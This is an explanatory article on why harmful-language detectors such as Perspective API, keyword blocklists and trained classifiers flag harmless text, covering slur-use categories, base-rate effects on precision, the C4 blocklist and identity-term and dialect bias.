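# Context in harmful-language detection: why classifiers flag harmless text and whether added context helps

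## Harmful-language detection and words whose harm depends on use

Harmful-language detection is the automatic identification of text that abuses, threatens or demeans people. The term "harmful language" covers hate speech, slurs, abuse and toxic language, but the researchers and companies who build detectors define it differently. News sites and social networks use detectors to decide which comments to publish, hide or pass to a human moderator. AI developers run them on the text they use to train language models and on the text the models produce.

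Many words relevant to harmful-language detection are abusive in some uses and harmless in others. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020), in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, give examples from Reddit. Several contain the t-slur, a derogatory word for a transgender person. One commenter writes the word alone, as an insult. Another uses it with pride to call fellow trans people to a march. A third mentions the word without applying it to anyone, pointing out that it is a slur and asking somebody to stop. A fourth, a car enthusiast considering a tattoo, uses it as mechanics do, as short for a vehicle's transmission.

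Only the first commenter attacks anybody. A false positive is a harmless text, or a harmless use of a term, that a system flags as harmful, so a detector that flags all four comments catches one insult and produces three false positives. Flagging none of them would avoid false positives but miss the insult.

The difficulty extends beyond slurs. *Don't Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and colleagues, 2025) presents a vocabulary of 687 contentious terms in five languages, compiled for museums and archives. About a quarter of the terms also have a neutral use. For example, "race" can mean a supposed division of humanity or a contest of speed.

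### From text to flag

Most detectors compute a score for a piece of text, usually between 0 and 1, and flag the text if its score is above a threshold the operator has chosen. In Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, for example, a friendly greeting gets a low toxicity score and another comment gets 0.9.

The operator decides what happens after a comment is flagged. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a page of documentation for an older version of its news-comment software, describes a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment scores higher, the commenter sees a warning and can rewrite it. If the new version still scores above 0.8, the software withholds it from the page and queues it for a moderator.

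The scores in that software came from Perspective API, a service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Kurrek and colleagues tried the same service on their Reddit comments. One comment, which scored 0.889, recalls a stranger calling the commenter an ethnic slur and the f-slur, a derogatory word for a gay man. Software with Coral's default would have warned the commenter and held the comment back if they didn't reword it.

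Another of their examples is less clearly a false positive. A commenter objects to the t-slur and adds that the other person is "ignorant as hell", and Perspective scored the comment 0.953. The commenter is not using the slur against anyone, but the comment is rude, and rudeness is part of what Perspective measures. Whether a flag counts as a false positive depends on what the operator wanted to detect.

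How many harmless comments a classifier flags also depends on its threshold. Raising it spares more harmless comments but misses more harmful ones. Researchers who use Perspective often set the threshold at 0.7 or another convenient value, and often don't report the choice, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) complain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*.

### Keyword lists, trained classifiers and prompted models

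The oldest kind of detector is the keyword list, also called a lexicon or blocklist. It flags any text that contains a listed term, without computing a score. A list that contains the t-slur therefore flags a mechanic who uses the word to mean a car's transmission as well as a bully who uses it as an insult.

A trained classifier learns from a large number of texts that people have labeled harmful or harmless, finding which features go with which label. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues trace this line of work from support vector machines, a statistical method for separating classes, through several kinds of neural network to recent transformers. Many of these transformers are contextual encoders, models such as BERT that represent each word based on the words around it in the same text. A contextual encoder can in principle distinguish the transmission from the insult. But any such classifier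 judges a text by its resemblance to the labeled examples. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, warned on an early page that its models would falsely flag comments resembling earlier toxic ones. It advised against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors".

An operator can give a prompted language model a written policy along with the text to be judged. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes platforms moving to language models as Perspective closes. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation returns a score for each of a fixed set of categories, such as hate and harassment. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 labels text safe or unsafe and names a hazard category. Google's ShieldGemma takes a written policy and returns the probability that the text violates it, based on how likely the model is to answer "Yes" rather than "No". As with an ordinary classifier, someone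 still has to choose the threshold for a violation (Chance and Chang used 0.5). General-purpose models can also explain a verdict in prose, which keyword lists and ordinary classifiers cannot do.

Newer methods are sometimes combined with older ones. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues built a tool that begins with a word list and uses a language model to examine the surrounding passage only when a listed term is ambiguous. The tool has processed more than 7.9 million catalogue records.

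### Perspective API

Much of the published evidence on false positives concerns one trained classifier, Perspective, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 as a free API that other programs can call over the internet. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of the conversation. The service returns a toxicity score and, on request, scores for narrower attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. It covers 18 languages.

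Toxicity in this sense is broader than hate speech, which targets people for characteristics such as race or religion. Some researchers who study hate speech with Perspective therefore use its identity-attack score and acknowledge that it is an imperfect match. Hartmann and colleagues found that others use the toxicity score without mentioning the difference.

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it and sorted 223 of them by purpose. In 83, researchers tested Perspective as one detector among others. In the other 140, they used it as a measuring tool: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training text. When Perspective scored harmless text as toxic in those 140 papers, researchers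 counted it as toxic in their findings or removed it from the training data.

Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a collection that was half toxic and half not, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such comments on a real site are toxic. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, with no information about who wrote it, to whom or in reply to what. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues report that when another group of researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Two studies that used Perspective may therefore have tested rather different models, and a result from 2020 may not hold for later versions.

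Perspective will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw accepted requests for access and for larger quotas only until February 2026, and it offers no direct help with migration. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has shrunk. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to study its past behaviour after it closes, but not to score new text with it.

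### Four uses of a slur

Identifying which slurs a classifier has flagged by mistake requires categories for the ways people use slurs. Kurrek and colleagues took three categories from the philosopher Christopher Hom's account of racial epithets and added a fourth, homonyms, after reading their data. Annotators applied the scheme to 39,811 Reddit comments, each containing the f-slur, the t-slur or the n-slur (a derogatory word for a Black person).

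| Category | What the writer does with the word | Comments | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Derogatory | Conveys contempt for a person or group | 20,531 | 51.6% |
| Appropriative | Belongs to the targeted group and uses the word for a purpose of its own, without the contempt | 553 | 1.4% |
| Non-derogatory, non-appropriative | Quotes, discusses, recalls or objects to the word, or uses it sarcastically | 16,729 | 42.0% |
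| Homonym | Means something else, such as a transmission | 1,998 | 5.0% |

The two middle categories differ in whether the slur remains offensive. In an appropriative use, or reclamation, it does not. When somebody quotes a slur or reports having heard it, the word is still offensive, but the writer is not aiming it at anyone. A detector can often recognize quotation from clues in the text, such as quotation marks or a verb of saying, but a reclaimed slur and a hostile one can appear in identical sentences.

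When writers apply a slur to themselves, it counts as derogatory if they mean it as a put-down and as reclamation if they use it with pride. Pairs of annotators agreed on nearly four in five comments overall, but disagreed on 68% of those finally labelled as reclamation, compared with 9% of those labelled derogatory. Reclamation, the rarest category in the corpus, is thus also the hardest for people to recognise from the text.

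The shares in the table don't represent Reddit as a whole. Kurrek and colleagues deliberately drew on supportive, hostile and general communities, because a random sample would have contained very little reclamation or counterspeech (speech that answers or challenges hateful speech). The proportions also vary by word. About 59% of the comments with the f-slur or the t-slur were derogatory, compared with 38% of those with the n-slur, and the t-slur accounted for almost all the homonyms. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) applies Kurrek and colleagues' scheme, with four small changes, to slurs in posts about gender and sexuality.

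### Kinds of context

"Context" can mean several things, and a detector may have one kind but not the others. The nearest kind is the surrounding words. If "transmissions" appears in the same sentence as the t-slur, the term almost certainly refers to a vehicle part, and any contextual encoder has access to that clue. The other kinds lie outside the text, and a classifier that receives some of them is called context-aware.

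In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked at harmless tweets that detectors had given high hate scores. They found many replies that could not be judged without the preceding conversation. In one, the writer says of illegal migrants that "they say it themselves", but what they say is in the tweet being answered.

Whether a comment is derogatory also depends on who wrote it. Kurrek and colleagues took 100 comments that annotators had labelled derogatory, all from a subreddit where trans people parody talk about trans people, and labelled them again with the full history of the user and the thread in view. The new label differed in 44 cases, which shows that even careful human readers make many mistakes without this context. The figure would surely be lower elsewhere, because comments on a parody forum are especially hard to judge in isolation. The second reading also added the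 user's history and the thread's together, so their effects can't be separated.

Knowing the speaker's identity does not always settle whether a slur is harmful. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about slurs that target their own groups, including whether each use was reclaimed to express pride or camaraderie within the group. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

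A comment's context also includes the community where it appears, with its members and habits. In the Reddit corpus, the homonyms cluster in subreddits about cars, and the reclaimed uses cluster in subreddits of gay and trans users. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022) uses the subreddit name attached to each comment in that corpus to study what the community adds. A word's harm can also differ between language communities. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues put "queer" in the English part of their vocabulary because English speakers once used it as an insult, but left it out of the Italian part because Italian borrowed the word later and only in its positive sense.

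A word's harm also depends on when it is used. Chance and colleagues recount that American entertainment of the early 2000s treated the f-slur as more or less acceptable, until advocacy in the mid-2010s drew attention back to its harm. *HALTT* (2026), a lexicon of hateful terms through time, records neutral and derogatory senses of the same words and counts the words in texts from 1770 to 1964 and from 2001 to 2024. The counts do not separate the senses, so they show that a word was in use but not what people meant by it.

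### Measuring the errors

Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% are hateful. Its detector catches 95% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Each post is either hateful or harmless, and either flagged or not, which gives the four cells of a confusion matrix.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful | 9,500 (true positives) | 500 (false negatives) | 10,000 |
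| Harmless | 49,500 (false positives) | 940,500 (true negatives) | 990,000 |

The usual measures are ratios of these cells. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the system flags, here 9,500 out of 10,000, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, 49,500 out of 990,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. The detector flagged 59,000 posts, of which 9,500 were harmful, so its precision is about 16%, and roughly five in six flagged posts are harmless.

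This is surprising only because recall and the false-positive rate each look at one row of the table, while precision mixes the two, and the harmless row is 99 times as large. If *p* is the prevalence of hateful posts, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Keeping the detector exactly as it is and changing only the prevalence gives the following.

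| Hateful posts per million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 100,000 (10%) | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% |
| 500,000 (50%) | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |

Many test sets resemble the last row, including the Reddit slur corpus, where 52% of comments are derogatory. A developer who measures 95% precision on a balanced test set and then installs the detector on a site where 1% of posts are hateful should expect precision of about 16% if the false-positive rate stays the same. The rate on live traffic could well be lower, because every harmless comment in the Reddit corpus contains a slur, while most harmless posts on an ordinary site do not. For even half its flags to be correct at 1% prevalence, the detector would have to reduce its false-positive rate from 5% to just under 1%.

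The 1% assumed above is, if anything, too high. Tonneau and colleagues had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from one day in September 2022. They counted a tweet as hateful if it attacked, abused, threatened or promoted violence against people because of a characteristic such as race or gender. On average, 0.7% of tweets met that definition, and the share was below 2% in all eight languages and four countries. At 0.7%, the detector above would have a precision of 12%.

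They also ran real detectors on these tweets and measured average precision, which averages precision over the whole range of thresholds. It was 9.4%, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a suite of sentences written for testing. Part of that drop comes from the lower prevalence of hateful text in these tweets, since a program that scores texts at random has an average precision equal to the prevalence. The detectors also confused offensive tweets with hateful ones. On average, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. The models were those available in August 2024, and the prompted ones were small, with eight billion parameters, so the figures should not be used to judge the language models of 2026, although the random-scoring baseline is the same for any detector.

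Some measures don't show how many flags are wrong. Accuracy, the share of all texts that a system classifies correctly, is 95% in every row of the prevalence table, and a program that never flags anything would score 99% on the site with 1% hateful posts. That program would score only 50% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless texts that the system does not flag. But the detector in the table scores 95% on balanced accuracy too, whatever the prevalence. The choice of measure has some legal importance in Europe. According to the European Commission, the EU's Digital Services Act has required online intermediaries since February 2024 to publish yearly reports that include the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation.

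A company's reported error rate also depends on what the mistakes are divided by. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one action in twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals in one quarter of 2025 at less than 0.1% of everything people posted. The two figures are compatible because the first divides by Meta's actions and the second by all content. Both cover all of Meta's policies together, so precision on posts that contain a slur could be much better or much worse.

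## How keyword lists flag harmless text

The false positives of a keyword list depend on which terms are on it and on what the matching program counts as an occurrence.

### Matching step by step

The program usually first tokenises the text, splitting it into words and punctuation marks. It may then lemmatise the words, replacing each with its dictionary form, so that one entry on the list covers both a singular and its plural. Finally, it compares the words with the list. Exact matching flags a word only if the whole word equals a listed term, while substring matching also flags a longer word that contains the term.

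Suppose the list contains "ass" and the text is "Two asses grazed behind the classroom."

| Method | "asses" | "classroom" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact matching, words as written | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Exact matching after lemmatising | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Substring matching | Flagged | Flagged |

The first method correctly leaves this sentence unflagged, but it would also miss the plural when somebody uses it as an insult. Lemmatising catches the plural but wrongly flags the mention of donkeys. Substring matching adds a second false positive.

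Lemmatising also produces errors, especially on rare words. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues had to write 162 extra rules for the slurs and antiquated terms in their museum vocabulary. They could use exact matching because people writing catalogue records don't try to evade filters. Some social network users do, for instance by running words together, and operators accept the errors of substring matching to catch them.

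### Innocent matches

In April 1996 AOL's profanity filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. Such errors have since been known as the Scunthorpe problem. An operator can add exceptions, but each one helps only after somebody has noticed the mistake. The problem persists. In October 2026 the games publisher Chaosium said a main reason for renaming a god in its Cthulhu products was that automatic filters flagged the old name as containing the n-slur.

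A filter that matches only whole words would not flag Scunthorpe, but it can still flag a word that is also somebody's name. *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge* (Copp, Baldor and Vineys, 2025) describes a database of images that the US military had marked for deletion as diversity content. The database included several images of a dredging project in California, apparently because a local engineer in the picture had the surname Gay. It also included an image of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. According to an official cited by Bowman (2025), the review used search terms such as "gay" and "gender". The Pentagon was not looking for hate speech, but any blocklist that contains an identity term can fail in the same way. Software that recognises names can prevent some of these errors.

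Other words have a second, harmless meaning. The plural of the f-slur is also the name of a meatball dish from the English Midlands, and in 2011 a council's security software flagged a Dudley councillor's email that mentioned it. Unrelated uses of a word can outnumber the intended matches. Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues built *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, by searching subtitles, Reddit posts and podcast transcripts for nearly 700 slang terms and their variants. Most of the 197,958 examples they collected used the word in an unrelated sense, as happens with "mother" and "read".

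Word meanings also change, so a list from the years when English speakers used "queer" mainly as an insult will flag people who now use it to describe themselves, until somebody edits the list. A word can also be offensive in one language and harmless in another. The "cum" in "summa cum laude" is Latin for "with", but it is also a vulgar English word, and spam filters have blocked the CVs of graduates who listed the honour. In 2018 an American supermarket's website rejected the phrase in a cake order.

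### Hatebase and the precision of a list

The best-known list of hateful terms is Hatebase, which the Sentinel Project, a nonprofit that monitors hate speech, launched in 2013 and built up with volunteers. By 2018 it held more than 1,100 terms in 90 languages, according to The Sentinel Project's *Hate in every language we need your help* (2018). Hatebase's *What qualifies as hate speech?* defines hate speech as a term that categorises a group of people by malignant or subjective attributes. The definition does not consider how a writer uses the term. Hatebase's makers knew about this limit and called vocabulary "low-hanging fruit" when asked about context. They retired the project in 2022 and left the site up as an archive, so the list no longer follows changes in usage.

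Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, measured how often tweets containing Hatebase's terms express hatred. They searched Twitter for the terms, found 33,458 users who had used them, and downloaded those users' timelines, a total of 85.4 million tweets. From these they drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. Three or more crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, as offensive but not hate speech, or as neither. The researchers defined hate speech for the workers as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is meant to derogate, humiliate or insult its members, and told them that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hateful.

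A majority of coders agreed on a label for 24,802 tweets. They labeled only 5% as hate speech (1.3% unanimously), 76% as offensive, and 16.6% as neither. Some tweets in the last group were in the sample only because they contained words such as "charlie" or "bird", which Hatebase lists.

The 5% figure measures the list's precision, because every tweet in the sample contained a listed term, so a detector based on Hatebase would have flagged them all. The sample can't be used to calculate the list's recall or false-positive rate, because both require tweets that contain no listed term.

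Most of the 95% of flagged tweets that were not hate speech were still labeled offensive. If an operator wants to catch offensive language as well as hate speech, the same list on the same tweets has a precision of about 81%, and roughly one flag in six is false. The true share of harmless tweets is higher, because the offensive category includes people quoting rap lyrics or using a variant of the n-slur in everyday conversation. Some labels are also wrong. Coders marked as hateful a tweet that called for a boycott of a football team over its racist name, probably because they skimmed it and saw the name.

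Precision also varies with the words on the list. Every comment in Kurrek and colleagues' Reddit corpus contains at least one of three slurs, and they found 52% of the comments derogatory, so a list of those three slurs would have 52% precision on that corpus. The definitions and sampling differ, so the gap between 5% and 52% is only a rough guide, but a short list of unambiguous slurs should be wrong less often than a long one that includes ordinary words such as "bird". Davidson and colleagues drew the same conclusion and published a restricted version of Hatebase.

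Even a pruned list may not suit a new kind of text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) checked ordinary web pages against a version of the list refined by Davidson and colleagues. The five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white". These phrases may often have accompanied hatred in tweets from 2017, but on the web they will mostly appear in harmless text, such as biographies and descriptions of paint.

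### The blocklist behind C4

A moderator or an annoyed user may notice a false positive on a social network, but nobody is likely to notice one when a developer filters text to train a language model. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that Google used to train its T5 model. Its makers removed every page that contained even one entry from a public list of bad words. The stock-photo company Shutterstock had compiled the list to keep its search box from suggesting embarrassing queries. In *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, Shutterstock concedes that the choice of entries is subjective and gives the test as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?"

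Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the keyword list, which removes a page for a single match. The list cut the number of pages by under 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but the number of words and punctuation marks by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The removed pages were therefore more than three times as long, on average, as those that stayed. This is to be expected, since a longer page has more chances to contain a match.

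Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics.

They then looked at 22 patterns for identity terms and computed the pointwise mutual information between each term and removal:

PMI = log [ P(term and removal) / ( P(term) × P(removal) ) ].

The value is above zero when the list removed pages with that term more often than average. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", scored highest, well ahead of racial and ethnic terms. These scores rank the terms but don't give a removal rate for each. Dodge and colleagues also read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several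 were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most pages in this small sample were the kind the filter was meant to catch, but a substantial minority were false positives.

Dodge and colleagues measured removal rates by dialect, using a statistical model to assign each page to the variety of English it most resembled.

| Variety of English | Share of pages removed |
| --- | --- |
| African American | 42% |
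| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

One likely cause is that the list contains a variant of the n-slur that many Black speakers use among themselves. Nobody checked how many of the removed pages in each variety were harmless, so these are removal rates, not false-positive rates. The dialect model was also trained on tweets and may be less reliable on web pages. Even so, measurement error alone probably doesn't explain a sevenfold difference. After filtering, pages in African American English made up 0.07% of the corpus. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists on web text.

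Developers of some later corpora apply word lists to sites and addresses. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that excludes 4.6 million listed domains and scores each web address by the words in it, weighted by severity. A medical page with an innocuous address would pass. Blocking whole sites can also remove more harmless text. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes blocking any site where the share of pages with banned expressions exceeded a threshold. The developers deliberately favoured recall over precision and accepted that the blocklist would include many harmless sites.

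### Training-data filters in 2025 and 2026

The biggest change since C4 is that developers disclose less about their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had moved from publishing their filters to describing them in a sentence or not at all. For example, they found no mention of a filter for harmful text in the reports for DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. Outsiders therefore mostly don't know whether the largest developers still use keyword lists.

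Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several published filters on web pages from August 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. Shutterstock's list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions, depending on the group, while three trained classifiers each removed less than 1%. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Part of that gap comes from pornography, which the list is supposed to catch. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the lists and classifiers removed.

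In a follow-up audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared two lists and two classifiers on sentences that at least one of the four had flagged. Of these, Shutterstock's list flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The refined Hatebase list has no trans-related vocabulary, so it flagged slightly fewer of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%). These results show that a list's bias can depend on which words its compilers included. They don't measure how much of all writing about trans people either list would remove, because every sentence in the set had already triggered a filter.

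Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences for the audit and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The remaining 11.5% is not an estimate of the filters' precision, because the sample over-represents sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students weighed the downsides of removing a text against those of keeping it rather than judging whether it was harmful. Neither audit repeated the dialect measurement, so the 42% for African American English still describes a single crawl from 2019.

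Developers still write new keyword lists. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes one for removing discussion of misbehaving AI from training text, with entries such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". Its designers wanted it to catch all 230 relevant documents in a hand-labelled set while removing less than 10% of the training data. The list also flags articles on biology, software and military affairs. The designers had accepted in advance that they would lose some harmless text, which is defensible when missing a relevant document matters more than removing a harmless one.

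### What lists do well

Keyword lists remain in use mainly because they are fast. On a single graphics card, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues' tool processed 15,112 characters a second by matching alone, and 813 when a name filter and a language model checked the matches. At the scale of a training corpus, that difference may determine whether filtering is feasible at all. The blog post *Negative words can be harmful* defends lists on these grounds for corpora of trillions of words, though it calls Shutterstock's list outdated and urges people to stop using it.

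Lists are also transparent. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) points out that an operator can name the term that triggered a flag, so the person accused can contest it. This matters in countries where hate speech is a crime. Dodge and colleagues could work out exactly what the list had removed from C4 because both the list and the original crawl were public.

A list can also catch terms too rare for a classifier to have learned. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on their labelled tweets failed to recognise as hateful a tweet that used an uncommon slur and demanded the deportation of Chinese people. The Hatebase list had caught this tweet, which was in the sample because it contained one of the list's terms.

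These strengths make keyword lists better suited to a first pass than to a final decision. IFTAS, which supports moderators of small social networks, suggests using word lists either to restrict content or to flag it for human review, and advises caution with word filters in any language. Reviewing flagged posts can remove false positives but cannot catch hateful posts that contain no listed term.

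### How a list's errors reach classifiers

Because hate speech is rare in ordinary traffic, researchers often search for listed terms first and label the posts they find, as Davidson and colleagues did. Hateful posts without a listed term never reach the annotators, so a classifier trained on the collection gets few chances to learn what they look like. Annotators who react to a word without reading the sentence add wrong labels, and the classifier is then trained on those labels as if they were correct.

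Davidson and colleagues' own classifier shows the consequences, though it used simple word and phrase counts, so its results are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Its precision on hate speech was 44%, far above the raw list's 5%, and its recall was 61%. But the hateful tweets it labelled as neither hateful nor offensive tended to contain no slurs or curses, and many harmless tweets it misclassified mentioned race or sexuality. In one, a gay man was pleased that an openly queer actor had won the lead in a major film. Davidson and colleagues advised researchers to look for training examples that are hateful but lack the usual keywords.

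## Why trained classifiers react to single words

Although contextual encoders can take the surrounding words into account, many trained classifiers have treated certain words much as a keyword list does. Most research on the cause dates from 2017 to 2022 and covers systems that are now old, mainly small neural networks and the first contextual encoders. But the explanation applies to any classifier that learns from labelled examples.

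### How a word acquires weight

Training adjusts a classifier's internal weights to reduce the loss, which is the total error between its scores and the labels on the training examples. If most texts that contain a certain word are labeled "toxic", then raising the score of every text with that word lowers the loss, whatever the word means.

Suppose a training set has 100,000 comments, of which 9,600 are toxic, and 500 of the comments contain the word "gay".

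| | Toxic | Harmless | Share toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains "gay" | 288 | 212 | 57.6% |
| Does not contain "gay" | 9,312 | 90,188 | 9.4% |

With no information about a comment, the best a classifier can do is give every comment a score of 0.096, the overall share of toxic comments. The usual loss for one comment is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label. For the 500 comments with "gay", the total is

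288 × (−ln 0.096) + 212 × (−ln 0.904) ≈ 696.

If the classifier can also use the presence of "gay", its best score for those 500 comments is 0.576, and the total becomes

288 × (−ln 0.576) + 212 × (−ln 0.424) ≈ 341.

The higher score halves the loss on these comments, so training moves the classifier towards it. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier now flags all 500 comments, including the 212 harmless ones. Its accuracy on them rises from 42.4% to 57.6% because it catches the 288 toxic ones.

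Real classifiers use other words too, and a neural network can make the effect of "gay" depend on the surrounding words. But it learns to do so only if ignoring them noticeably increases the loss. The 212 harmless comments are 0.2% of the training set, so mistakes on them add little to the total loss.

A classifier can learn to give weight to a word unrelated to identity in the same way. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* reports that "football" and "commentator" correlated strongly with hate in one well-known dataset of tweets because of how the dataset's creators had searched for tweets.

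### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

The proportions in the example come from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). The researchers, who worked at Jigsaw, trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, using Perspective's definition of toxicity. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to statements such as "I am a gay man". To find out why, the researchers compared how often 51 identity terms appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. The last column below is calculated from their figures, assuming that 9.6% of comments are toxic, as in their test set. It is approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

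| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied share of comments with the term that are toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) trained a similar network on Wikipedia comments, then changed one word at a time in a test sentence. "Some people are gay" scored 0.98 for toxicity and "Some people are straight" scored 0.02. The sentence scored 0.46 with "Muslim", 0.28 with "Jewish" and 0.04 with "Christian".

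Dixon and colleagues measured the problem with 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic. They made these by inserting each identity term into the same templates, such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …". Because every term appears in the same sentences, any difference in error rates between terms must come from the terms themselves. They added up the differences between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate:

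Σ | FPR − FPR<sub>t</sub> |, summed over all terms *t*.

They rebalanced the training data by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly, enough to bring the share of toxic texts for each term down to the average. They did this separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. The sum of differences fell by 29%, but rose by 5% when they added the same number of random passages instead.

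Rebalancing did not appear to reduce recall. The corresponding sum for missed toxic sentences also fell, by 16%. On ordinary comments the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one, went from 0.960 to 0.959. But these sums measure how unevenly the classifier treats different terms, so they would also be low for a classifier that wrongly flagged sentences equally often for every term. The template sentences are also much simpler than real comments. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) later used a large set of real comments, annotated for the identities they mention, and found bias in existing public models too.

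### Labels given without knowledge of dialect

In the Wikipedia data, a classifier could go wrong even if every label was correct, because there were too few harmless examples. In other datasets, the labels may be wrong. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined this possibility for African American English. They used the tweets Davidson and colleagues had collected with Hatebase and a second set of about 100,000 tweets, which crowd workers had labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. They used a statistical model to estimate each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary.

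In the first dataset, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive", and in the second it correlated at 0.35 with "abusive". These correlations don't prove that the labels are biased, since the tweets in one dialect might really have been more offensive, particularly in a collection gathered by searching for slurs. Sap and colleagues therefore also trained a classifier on each dataset and compared its errors across dialects. Among tweets not labeled offensive, the first classifier marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. For the second classifier and the label "abusive", the corresponding figures were 26.0% and 4.5%. The tweets without these labels include some hateful ones, so these are not quite false-positive rates for harmless text.

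The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on African American English than on white-aligned English (94.3% versus 87.5%), probably because most of the African American English tweets in that dataset were labeled "offensive". A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The error rates could also understate it, because if an annotator wrongly labels a friendly tweet as offensive and the classifier flags it, the flag counts as correct.

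Sap and colleagues tested whether knowing a tweet's dialect changes how people label it. Crowd workers judged whether each of 1,351 tweets could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of answers were "yes" with the text alone, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the instructions about race. When workers were asked whether a tweet offended them personally, only the instructions about race made a significant difference.

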